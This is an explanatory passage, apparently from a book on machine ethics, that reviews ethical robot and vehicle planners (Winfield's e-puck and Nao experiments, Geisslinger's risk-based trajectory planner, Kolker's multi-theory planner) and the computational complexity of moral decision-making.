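A robot has to use its scores and memory while people are moving around it. The few robots that do this predict the results of their possible actions and choose one, usually once or twice a second.

### One turn of the decision cycle

One turn of the cycle takes the robot through Gips's four components in order, after which it acts and starts again. For the care robot, errors can enter at every step:

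1. The robot senses its surroundings and estimates the present state, including where Ada is and which way she is moving. If a door hides her from the camera, every later step starts from a mistake.
2. It lists candidate actions, such as staying put or going round either side of the table. The best option may be missing from the list.
3. It simulates each candidate for some seconds ahead, including what the people nearby will do. The model of the people is usually the weakest part, since Ada may stop, turn or react to the robot.
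4. It scores the predicted results. If the simulator produces only one future per action, the score is the utility of a single guess and not an expected utility.
5. It starts the action with the best score. Its wheels may slip, and Ada has moved since the robot last looked.
6. After a fraction of a second it returns to the first step. This lets it correct earlier errors, but it may also drop a plan halfway through.

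### A robot that keeps others out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built this cycle for an e-puck, a wheeled robot small enough to hold in one hand. The robot, called A, drove around an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. To reach its goal, it had to get past a "hole" 60 centimetres square that existed only in the software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a person. H drove in a straight line and swerved away from obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, so A could save H only by getting in its way.

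A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the experimenters gave A the hole's location. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop that communicated with A over WiFi.

The laptop had half a second for each decision. The Stage simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in that half second. Winfield and colleagues chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which let them simulate about 30 actions, each a move to a point on a six-by-five grid around the hole and the goal. Looking a minute ahead would have left time for only five actions. Trying every pair of consecutive ten-second actions would have taken 900 simulations of 20 seconds each, or half a minute of computing.

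Half a second between decisions was comfortable because the robots moved slowly. H covered 0.7 metres in ten seconds, so it moved 3.5 centimetres between decisions. A person walking at a normal pace would move about 70 centimetres in that time.

Winfield and colleagues explained the scoring with a simpler case that had four actions and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
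|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, causing a minor collision to prevent a fall.

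With 30 actions, the researchers needed a formula instead of a table. They used potential functions, which give every point on the floor a value, so that the robot moves toward better points. One function drew A toward its goal. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, a stronger function drew A toward that robot. The software then also considered the predicted danger to everyone. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the result as a weighted sum of four things: how close the action takes A to its goal, whether it endangers A, whether it endangers one of the "humans", and how close it takes A to them.

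The last item guides the robot toward useful actions, as a shaping reward does, but is not itself a benefit to anyone. Winfield and colleagues included it because it made A react faster. It does no harm in an arena where A helps people by standing close to them. In a care home, however, a robot with the same term would crowd people whenever it predicted danger, even if fetching a nurse would be best.

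In every run, A avoided the hole when it was alone, and when H was present, A left its route, blocked H and then continued to its goal. Four seconds into the run that the paper illustrates, A predicted that H would fall, and it reached H 1.6 seconds later. A's simulations had H moving straight ahead at its current speed, which was not quite accurate. But A started a new simulation from fresh measurements every half second, so its errors shrank as it got closer.

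The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the paper for Winfield and judged that the robot was ethical in a limited sense, because it takes consequences into account, and almost any moral theory gives these some weight. Winfield called it an "ethical zombie", since it cannot choose its rules or justify what it did. He explained on Robohub, a robotics news site, that the simulator is meant to act as a governor. It runs alongside the ordinary controller and rules out bad actions, but does not issue commands. In the rescue, however, the ordinary controller would have driven to the goal, so the ethical software in effect determined where A went.

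### Why the robot saved neither of two

In the third trial, another e-puck, H2, headed for the hole from the same distance as H. Over 33 runs, A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, for a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66.

In *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2014) wrote that A clearly had time to save one robot. The videos showed A "dithering". It started toward one robot, turned toward the other, and lost the time it needed to reach either. In one failed run, A had detected both dangers by the 5.7-second mark and had missed its chance by the 10.5-second mark, about ten decisions later. If Winfield was right about the time, A would have made at least 33 rescues by picking one robot in each run and staying with it.

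A's scores favoured neither H nor H2, which seems morally correct, since the two were equally far from the hole and nothing made one matter more. But A frequently replanned from scratch, which corrected its predictions, and kept no record of which robot it had set out to save. With the scores tied, a tiny difference in the measured positions could send A toward H, and half a second later another could send it toward H2.

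Most of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so in some runs A detected one danger first and was already on its way when it detected the other. In the three runs where A rescued both robots, it reached the first quickly enough to get to the second as well.

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a tie-breaking rule, but decided that such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide, for example, that a robot should save the younger person. But the rule "keep going toward the one you started with" favours nobody, so their reason is a weak one for having no rule at all. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov had described a similar rule in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms chooses at random and then sticks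 to its choice.

Calculating expected utilities might have stopped A's wavering without an extra rule. Once A has moved toward H, it is more likely to reach H in time than H2. If its chances are 0.9 for H and 0.7 for H2, continuing is worth 0.9 of a rescue and turning back is worth 0.7. But A's simulator predicted only one outcome for each action, so a rescue that A would barely manage scored about the same as an easy one.

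### The humanoid version

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the design to Nao robots, which are roughly knee-high humanoids. One Nao had an "Ethical Layer" that checked its ordinary controller's plans, and another stood in for a human. They walked around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two small tables, one of which the researchers labelled dangerous.

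The Ethical Layer ran about once a second and considered at most five actions: going to either table, or going to one of three points on the human's predicted path. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the e-puck had evaluated every point on its grid, whereas the Nao examined only a chosen subset. Vanderelst and Winfield justified the short list by citing evidence that people compare only two or three strategies at a time. That shows a short list can work if it contains the right options. However, people are also good at thinking of the right options, whereas the researchers chose them for the robot.

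The ethical robot guessed which table the human was heading for from the direction of the human's gaze. It discarded any point it could not reach first, then extrapolated both paths in straight lines and assumed the two would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. The robot walked at up to 8 centimetres a second and the human at 3, which gave the robot time to intercept.

The predicted safety of the human was

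$$I = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

where $d$ is the human's predicted final distance from the dangerous table in metres. Safety is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If an action leaves the human with a safety of 0.75 or less, that figure is the action's whole score. If it leaves the human safer than that, which means more than about 36 centimetres away, the score depends only on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys orders. Vanderelst and Winfield picked the shape of the curve arbitrarily and reported that other values gave similar behaviour.

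They wanted the robot to follow Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. They did not claim that these were the right laws, only that they made a convenient test. The robot passed all four experiments:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Heading for the dangerous table, with no order and the human standing still | Went to the safe table |
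| Ordered to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| Human walking to the dangerous table | Blocked the human's path, although this put the robot closer to the danger |
| The same, but with an order to go to the safe table | Blocked the human first, then obeyed |

Vanderelst and Winfield also added a rule against needless switching. The Ethical Layer imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. They introduced this rule to deal with noise and never tested it with two people in danger. It would probably keep a robot from turning back once it was on its way to one of them. But if the two rescues scored the same at the start, the layer would impose neither, and the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing before.

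*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) used the same kind of layer in a different task, where a human had to choose between two buttons. If she started toward the wrong one, the robot waved its arms to stop her and pointed out the right one.

### Sharing out risk on the road

An automated vehicle has to make similar predictions faster, and usually about several people at once. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that samples many trajectories, estimates the risk each one creates for every road user, and follows the one with the lowest total cost. It plans again at the next time step. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

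For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability $p$ of a collision by the harm $H$ that the collision would do. A neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go and how uncertain that is, which yields $p$. The harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical model of American crash data, which estimates the probability of a serious injury. Its most important input is how sharply the crash would change a person's speed:

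$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{rel}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two parties and $v_{rel}$ is their relative speed. If a 1500-kilogram car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres a second, and she and her bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms, her speed changes by 9.4 metres a second and the car's by 0.6. The model also uses the angle and area of impact, and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

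A road user's risk from a trajectory is the highest value that $p \times H$ reaches at any moment. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same possible crash many times. But under the maximum, driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds counts as no riskier than doing it for one second, provided the momentary risk is the same.

The planner then combines the risks according to four principles:

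$$J_{risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The first term, $J_B$, is the average risk to all road users, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favours equality. $J_M$ is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. $J_R$ gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule. The $w$'s are weights.

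Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation, illustrates the choice with a car that is driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck protects the passenger but endangers the cyclist. With invented risks, in thousandths, and leaving out the truck driver, who would probably be unhurt:

| Position | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Difference | Average plus difference |
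|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 7 | 11.5 |
| In the middle | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | **4.5** |
| Near the truck | 5 | 1 | **3** | 4 | 7 |

A selfish planner would drive near the cyclist, and one that minimised average risk would drive near the truck. With equal weights on the average and the difference, the car stays in the middle. The greatest possible harm is similar for all three positions, because hitting the cyclist at a given speed would injure her about as badly from any of them. That term mainly favours lower speeds.

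The equality term can make the planner favour an action that is worse for one person and better for nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose following another vehicle more closely raises the passenger's risk from 3 to 4 and leaves the cyclist's at 4. The average rises to 4, but the difference falls to 0, so the total drops from 4.5 to 4 and the planner counts this as an improvement. With these formulas, this can happen whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, however many road users there are, because raising the lowest of $n$ risks by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon/n$ to the average and takes $2\varepsilon/n$ off the equality term. The costs of discomfort and delay, which the planner adds to the cost of risk, may outweigh this effect. A more reliable remedy is to keep $w_E$ below half of $w_B$, or to replace equality with extra weight for whoever bears the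 most risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues wanted the responsibility term to make a rule-breaker's risk count for less, but never to count as a good thing. In the preprint's formulas, the average divides each risk by the number of road users, but the responsibility term does not. With five road users, the two terms together would give a negative weight to the risk of anyone whose responsibility is above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would reward the car for endangering him. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users as well gives the intended result.

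Before comparing costs, the planner sets aside any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. For example, the vehicle may stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking her. If no trajectory is acceptable, the planner minimises only the cost of risk, leaving out comfort and speed. Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose a figure for the maximum. They thought society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

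They tested the planner in 2000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real roads and others constructed to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight and compared the results with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, and both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner left the car's occupants with about the same risk as the selfish planner did and substantially lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

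The total harm to other road users in accidents was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents, and they may well be right. But the lower risks are the planner's own estimates of what it was designed to minimise, so they are weaker evidence than fewer injuries would be. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle.

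The paper gives no computing time per decision. According to the code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all 2000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel threads and a graphics processor, or about 14 minutes of one thread per scenario. If each decision took a tenth of a second, a scenario would contain more than 8000 decisions, and test scenarios for such planners are usually much shorter. The research code therefore probably ran too slowly to keep up with real traffic, although the total includes time spent saving log files and gives little indication of how fast an optimised version could run.

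### Later work on ethical driving

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) kept the idea of assigning a risk to each road user but improved the neural network that predicts their movements. Prediction is a sensible place to start because an error in $p$ distorts every principle. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich, where the original planner was developed, announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

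Geisslinger's dissertation again evaluates the planner in 2000 simulated scenarios. It also replaces the arbitrary equal weights of the principles with weights derived from participants' preferences in a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. These answers may depend on how the question is asked. The dissertation cites research in which people agreed that vehicles should minimise overall risk but tended to prefer vehicles that would protect them first.

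*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers human reasons instead of risk alone. It draws on the literature on meaningful human control, in which philosophers have argued that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves. For example, a cyclist may want more room because she feels unsafe, which a calculation of injuries would miss.

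### Planning with several moral theories at once

The planners for vehicles and robots combine everything into one score, and someone has to choose the weights. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by Kolker and colleagues, instead keeps moral theories separate and looks for the plan that is easiest to defend afterwards.

The model is a Markov decision process with a fixed horizon, in which a set of moral theories replaces the single reward. Each theory can measure outcomes differently. The measure might be a number for a utilitarian theory, or only whether a theft occurred for a theory that forbids theft. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories or give them equal rank. If one theory ranks higher, the planner follows a lower-ranked theory only where doing so does not conflict with the higher-ranked one.

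The decision rule comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which is to imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. The planner does this as follows:

1. It finds the policies that no other policy beats on every count, and lists the histories each could produce, with their probabilities.
2. It compares each history with the histories of the other policies. A theory objects to a history if another policy produced a better one and could also have been expected to do better beforehand.
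3. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that meet an objection, counting them again for further objections. The total is the policy's *non-acceptability*.
4. It picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

The test problem, a standard one in machine ethics, concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and may die unless he steals some from his neighbour Carla, who may then die. In the simple version, Hal can wait two hours for a delivery, with a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, or 84 per cent overall. If he steals the insulin at once, the probability is 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death scores −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4.

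Suppose the only theory is utilitarian and these are the only two policies. If Hal waits and dies, waiting is open to the objection that stealing might have saved both people and had the better expected result. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.84. The same objection does not apply if Hal steals and both die, because waiting had the worse expected result. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 0, so the planner chooses it.

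With one utilitarian theory, this rule always agrees with maximising expected utility. There can be an objection to a policy only if another policy has a higher expected utility, so there is never an objection to the best policy. Any policy with a lower expected utility has at least one possible outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best policy, so there is always an objection to it. The method can differ from maximising expected utility only when there are several theories, or when a theory does not compare policies by expected utility.

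With several theories, however, the rule does not account for how serious each harm is. Suppose two theories have equal rank, one counting only Ada's welfare and the other only Ben's. The first plan will certainly give Ada a mild headache and leave Ben unharmed. The second spares Ada the headache but gives Ben a 90 per cent chance of dying. The first plan is certain to be worse by Ada's theory, while the second has only a 90 per cent chance of being worse by Ben's, so the planner chooses the second.

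Kolker and colleagues reject utilitarianism as the sole method partly because scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100 makes ten injuries as bad as one death. A rule that can select a probable death over a certain headache has a worse problem. One defence of the rule is that different moral theories may have no common scale, so it may be impossible to compare the seriousness of a broken duty with that of a loss of welfare. That defence doesn't apply to Ada and Ben, because a single utilitarian theory could compare their welfare. A designer should therefore avoid giving each person a separate theory, although the experiments did this with Hal and Carla.

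In those experiments, the delivery was 200 minutes away and Hal made a decision every ten minutes. He could wait, go to Carla's house, search it, leave a large or small payment, take the insulin or go home. Without insulin, he had a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step, so his chance of surviving all 20 steps by waiting was about one in 90 million. Carla had a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step without her insulin.

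When Hal and Carla had equal rank, the planner told Hal to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla ranked above Hal, it told him to wait. Adding a rule against theft at the same rank raised the non-acceptability to 0.237 but did not change the decision. Under a rule that allowed theft if he paid, Hal left the larger sum.

The planner can also handle ordinary goals by limiting the resources it may use for moral actions along the way. Without a limit, a system that manages a company's investments might keep donating to charity until the company went bankrupt. The limit allows some donations while leaving enough money to reach the goal.

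The planner solved each of the seven versions of the problem in 52 to 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. In that time it worked out a complete policy for all 200 minutes, which it does before Hal acts. The problem was tiny, with 286 combinations of state and time. Adding theories tended to increase the running time. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory to grow exponentially, because the method compares individual histories. They recommend the planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny, and suggest sampling histories as one way to extend it.

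### How the four systems compare

| System | People considered | Actions compared | How far ahead | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues, e-puck | 1 or 2 stand-ins | About 30 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds per decision |
| Vanderelst and Winfield, Nao | 1 stand-in | At most 5 | To the end of each predicted walk | About 1 second per decision |
| Geisslinger and colleagues, vehicle | Every road user the car detects | A sampled set of trajectories | An adjustable planning horizon | 48 hours for 2000 scenarios |
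| Kolker and colleagues, insulin | 2 | A few in each state | 20 steps, or 200 minutes | 52–77 milliseconds for the whole policy |

The times are not directly comparable. The e-puck and the Nao had to keep choosing actions as their surroundings changed, and the e-puck relied on a laptop for this. Hal's planner plans much further ahead, but only because someone had already reduced three hours of events to a small table of probabilities. The driving planner handles the most people and is the only one of the four that estimates harm from records of real injuries.

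All the tested situations were very narrow. Neither physical robot protected a human being. The e-puck's "people" could not see the hole and always swerved around obstacles, and the Nao's "person" stopped whenever the robot stood in front of it. A real person might step round the robot or ask it to move. The driving planner's 2000 scenarios were much more varied, but the other road users never responded to the car. The planner with several theories solved seven versions of one story, using probabilities its designers made up.

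The tests also covered a narrow range of harms, nearly all of them falls, collisions and deaths, which are much easier to predict than loneliness or a loss of independence. The e-puck and the Nao measured safety mainly by position, so neither could have detected that Ben was in pain. None of the four tests included a promise from the day before or a resident who had already waited three nights in a row, although the model that Kolker and colleagues use could represent such facts if a designer added them to its states.

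## How hard the exact calculation is

The planner that advised Hal about the insulin was fast because its problem was tiny. Its designers expected the amount of computation to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are right, a faster computer will not help much. We can use computational complexity theory, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, to identify which parts of a robot's calculation grow this way.

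### Tractable, NP-hard, PSPACE and undecidable

Complexity theorists measure a method's running time in basic steps instead of seconds, because the number of steps doesn't depend on the computer's speed. They usually count the steps needed in the worst case for a problem of a given size. A problem is *tractable* if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, such as $n^2$. With 60 possible tasks, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 3600 of them. One that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{18}$, which would take about 37 years at a billion steps a second, and each additional task doubles the time.

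Suppose the care robot has 480 minutes of battery and 30 possible tasks, each with a length in minutes and a benefit, and we want to know whether some selection of tasks fits the battery and has a total benefit of at least 100. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding up its minutes and benefits, but there are more than a billion possible selections. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions like this one, where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP itself. The battery question, known as the knapsack problem, is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-hard problem. Nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

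*PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, if a robot and Ada take turns acting, can the robot choose each of its actions in response to hers so that she ends up safe whatever she does? The computer can check one sequence of actions at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, so it needs little memory, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. Its hardest problems are called *PSPACE-complete*.

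Some problems are *undecidable*, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example, which Alan Turing found in 1936, is determining whether any given computer program will ever stop.

### Choosing with a perfect predictor

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies these ideas to moral theories. For consequentialism, it starts with an unrealistically easy problem and then removes the simplifying assumptions. At first, the robot has an "oracle" that correctly gives the moral value of any action in a single step.

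If the robot will perform only one action (problem C1), it can ask the oracle about each of its $n$ options and remember the best so far. This takes linear time, so twice as many options take twice as long. If the oracle gives separate values for pleasure, fairness and trust, and the robot adds them up (C2), it must ask three questions per action instead of one, which is still easily tractable.

Combinations are harder because actions can interact. A painkiller and a sleeping tablet might each do Ada good but harm her together, so the robot has to ask about the pair as well. Plans of at most two different actions (C3) require $n(n+1)/2$ questions. The number rises to $n^2$ if order counts, as it does when the robot is going to mop the floor and walk Ada across it. Plans of any length (C4) require $2^n - 1$ questions, because each action is either in the plan or not, and Stenseke leaves out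 the empty plan. If order counts, the number of plans is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions in the plan.

| Possible actions | Single actions | Up to two actions | Any combination | Any combination, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

Stenseke's own illustration is a salad bar. Thirty ingredients make over a billion possible salads, and a customer who imagined one a second would need 34 years to find the best. With 60 ingredients, imagining a billion salads a second would take 37 years. (The preprint says 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

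These counts assume that the oracle's answers follow no pattern, so any plan the robot has not asked about might be the best one. If actions never interacted, the robot could ask about each one separately and perform all those with a positive value. If they interacted only in pairs, it could work out the value of any plan from the answers to $n(n+1)/2$ questions. But finding the best plan would still be NP-hard in general, so the robot would have no known fast method that always works.

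Next, Stenseke let each action have several possible outcomes with known probabilities (C5). With $o$ outcomes per action, maximising expected utility takes about $n \times o$ steps, and so does the more cautious rule of choosing the action with the best worst outcome. The dispute over whether the robot should gamble on Ada staying in her chair is therefore purely moral at this stage.

### Working out the probabilities

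A real robot has no oracle and must calculate the probabilities itself. Stenseke's example (C6) is a Bayesian network, the kind of model the Utilibot was meant to use. It models a runaway trolley with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed, whether someone pulls a lever, and whether the trolley is heading for people on one track or the other. The network needs 22 numbers, compared with 255 for a full table of probabilities, because each variable depends directly on only a few others.

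A user could ask this network how likely a collision is on a public holiday, what pulling the lever would change, or which combination of causes best explains an accident. With eight variables, a computer can answer by checking all 256 combinations. But in larger networks, these questions can be very hard to answer even when the network's description is compact.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network can easily represent, for example, 60 light switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a lamp that lights only if the switches meet a long list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The probability that the lamp is lit is above zero exactly when some setting of the switches meets every condition. Deciding whether such a setting exists was the first problem proved NP-complete, so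 a fast general method for calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks would solve every problem in NP quickly. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating these probabilities is also NP-hard.

The second result is less of a problem when the present state is known. The robot can then simulate the next few minutes many times and count how often Ada falls. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of simulations, not the size of the network. Reasoning backwards from evidence is harder. If the robot detects a thud through the wall and has to estimate whether Ada has fallen, most of its simulated histories will contain no thud, so it can't use them. Small probabilities also require more precise estimates. An error of one percentage point is acceptable when estimating the chance of a spilled drink, but not a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

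The difficulty of exact inference depends largely on the shape of the network. If the variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, it takes about $nv^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of variables and $v$ is the number of values each can take. Twenty variables with four values each then need about 320 steps, although they have about a trillion combinations. Networks that are close to a simple tree are also easy. But as Stenseke points out, nothing guarantees that real situations can be represented by such convenient networks. A designer who deletes the link between Ada's new tablets and her balance will get a faster network that underestimates her risk.

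Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximation for networks in which no conditional probability is too close to zero. That condition is a problem for a moral utility function because deaths and serious injuries, which get very large negative scores, have probabilities close to zero in a well-run care home.

### Looking three seconds ahead

Stenseke's plans use each action at most once, but a moving robot can keep repeating the same action. A robot that has 10 possible actions, chooses one every 0.1 seconds and looks 3 seconds ahead has to plan 30 choices, which gives $10^{30}$ possible sequences. A computer that examined a billion sequences a second would need about 30 trillion years to examine them all. At that rate, the robot could examine $10^8$ sequences in the 0.1 seconds before its next choice, enough to look 0.8 seconds ahead.

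The planner does not have to examine every sequence. Turning left and then speeding up may leave the robot in the same state as speeding up and then turning left. If the Markov property holds, the best way to continue is the same in both cases, so the planner needs to work it out only once. It starts from the last step and works backwards, finding the best action in every state at every step.

Suppose the robot's state consists of its position on a floor of 100 by 100 squares, one of eight directions and one of five speeds. That makes 400,000 states. With 10 actions, 30 steps and one predicted result per action, the planner needs

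$$400{,}000 \times 10 \times 30 = 120{,}000{,}000$$

calculations, which take 0.12 seconds at a billion a second. So it can find the best of $10^{30}$ sequences in roughly the time between two choices.

This works because there are few states. If Ada is on the floor too, the planner has to consider every combination of her state and the robot's, because her movements depend on what the robot does. She can also be in any of 400,000 states, so the calculation takes 13 hours. If Ben joins them, it takes about 600 years. With four people, the planner needs $3 \times 10^{30}$ calculations, so it would do no better than by trying every sequence.

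An MDP whose states the designer lists one by one is therefore tractable, since the work grows polynomially with the length of the list. But the list grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. A hundred yes-or-no facts, including any that record promises or past waits, give about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ states. Stenseke writes that finite MDPs are generally not tractable, which is a fair summary for MDPs described by their features but wrong for those with listed states. Martin Mundhenk and colleagues, whom he cites, found that the problems range from very easy to harder than PSPACE, depending partly on how compactly the designer describes them.

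The calculation becomes easy again if people ignore the robot and it can predict where each of them will be at every moment. Their positions then depend only on the time, so the planner can go back to its 400,000 states, however many people there are, and only has to check each predicted position when it scores a step. The other road users in the driving planner's 2000 test scenarios behaved this way. In a care home, though, a robot that assumed this would calculate no benefit from warning Ada about a wet floor, because its model would have her walk across it regardless.

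### When the robot cannot see everything

The robot rarely knows the full state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives observations, such as a sound from the next room, and keeps a probability for each possible state. An exact solution also includes the correct value of gathering information, so the robot can use it to decide when it is worth going to Ben's door to see whether he is in pain.

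The robot's plan must now cover every possible series of observations. With 10 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, a 30-step search has $100^{30} = 10^{60}$ branches. Merging branches rarely helps, because two different series of observations usually leave the robot with different probabilities. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that POMDPs with a finite horizon are PSPACE-complete, even if the designer lists every state. A computer can search the branches one at a time without much memory, but there is probably no general way to avoid an exponential search.

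Without a horizon, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves more than a given expected value. Of the results in this area, this one probably matters least in practice, since any fixed horizon makes the problem decidable. If the designer discounts later welfare at a constant rate, the robot can also get within any chosen margin of the best value while ignoring everything after some distant step. A designer who gives later welfare its full weight can't use discounting, and so has to pick a date at which to stop counting.

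Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied the *restless bandit*, a problem close to the care robot's daily work. It is named after slot machines whose payouts keep changing even when nobody plays them. Stenseke's version is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where a babysitter knows only what the child in front of her is doing. In the care robot's case, one robot must decide which of five residents to visit next. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even when every change is certain. It is just as hard to tell whether the best achievable reward is above zero, which rules out any efficient general method that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best result. Guarantees become possible if the robot only has to visit one resident at a time on average, but that would allow it to be in two rooms at once on some evenings, which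 a real robot can't do.

The calculation is harder still with several robots. Suppose two robots patrol separate corridors, and each has to act without knowing what the other has heard. The best choice for the first may depend on what the second would do after every series of sounds it might have heard. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for even two such agents over a finite horizon is complete for a class called NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). NEXP-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time method, whereas this is only believed of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems. If the two robots could share everything they observe, instantly and reliably, a single planner could treat them as one robot, and the problem would become an ordinary POMDP. A good radio link may therefore help a care home more than a faster processor.

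### Whether it is cheaper to check a rule

Many people in machine ethics assume that following rules takes less computing than maximising utility. Some evidence supports this for humans. Joshua Greene and colleagues found that a second mental task slowed participants' utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements. The results for computers are more mixed.

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontologism, and analysed the time needed to test it. Hedonism was the least complex, and the other two were equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, state that consequentialism and deontologism both take exponential time in the worst case.

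Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, asked how hard it is to judge whether a plan is permissible when the robot already has a complete one, and found a large difference between rules and utilitarianism. In their model nothing is uncertain, and every action and fact has a moral value. They tested six principles on the standard trolley problem with a lever, and on a variant in which a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path.

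| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of judging it | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Polynomial | Yes | Yes, unless pushing is labelled bad |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state has a higher total | PSPACE-complete | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not have prevented any of the harm | co-NP-complete | No | No |
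| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |
| Double effect | No action is bad in itself, the goal is good, no harm is a means to it, and the final state has a positive total | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have prevented any of the harm | PSPACE-complete | No | No |

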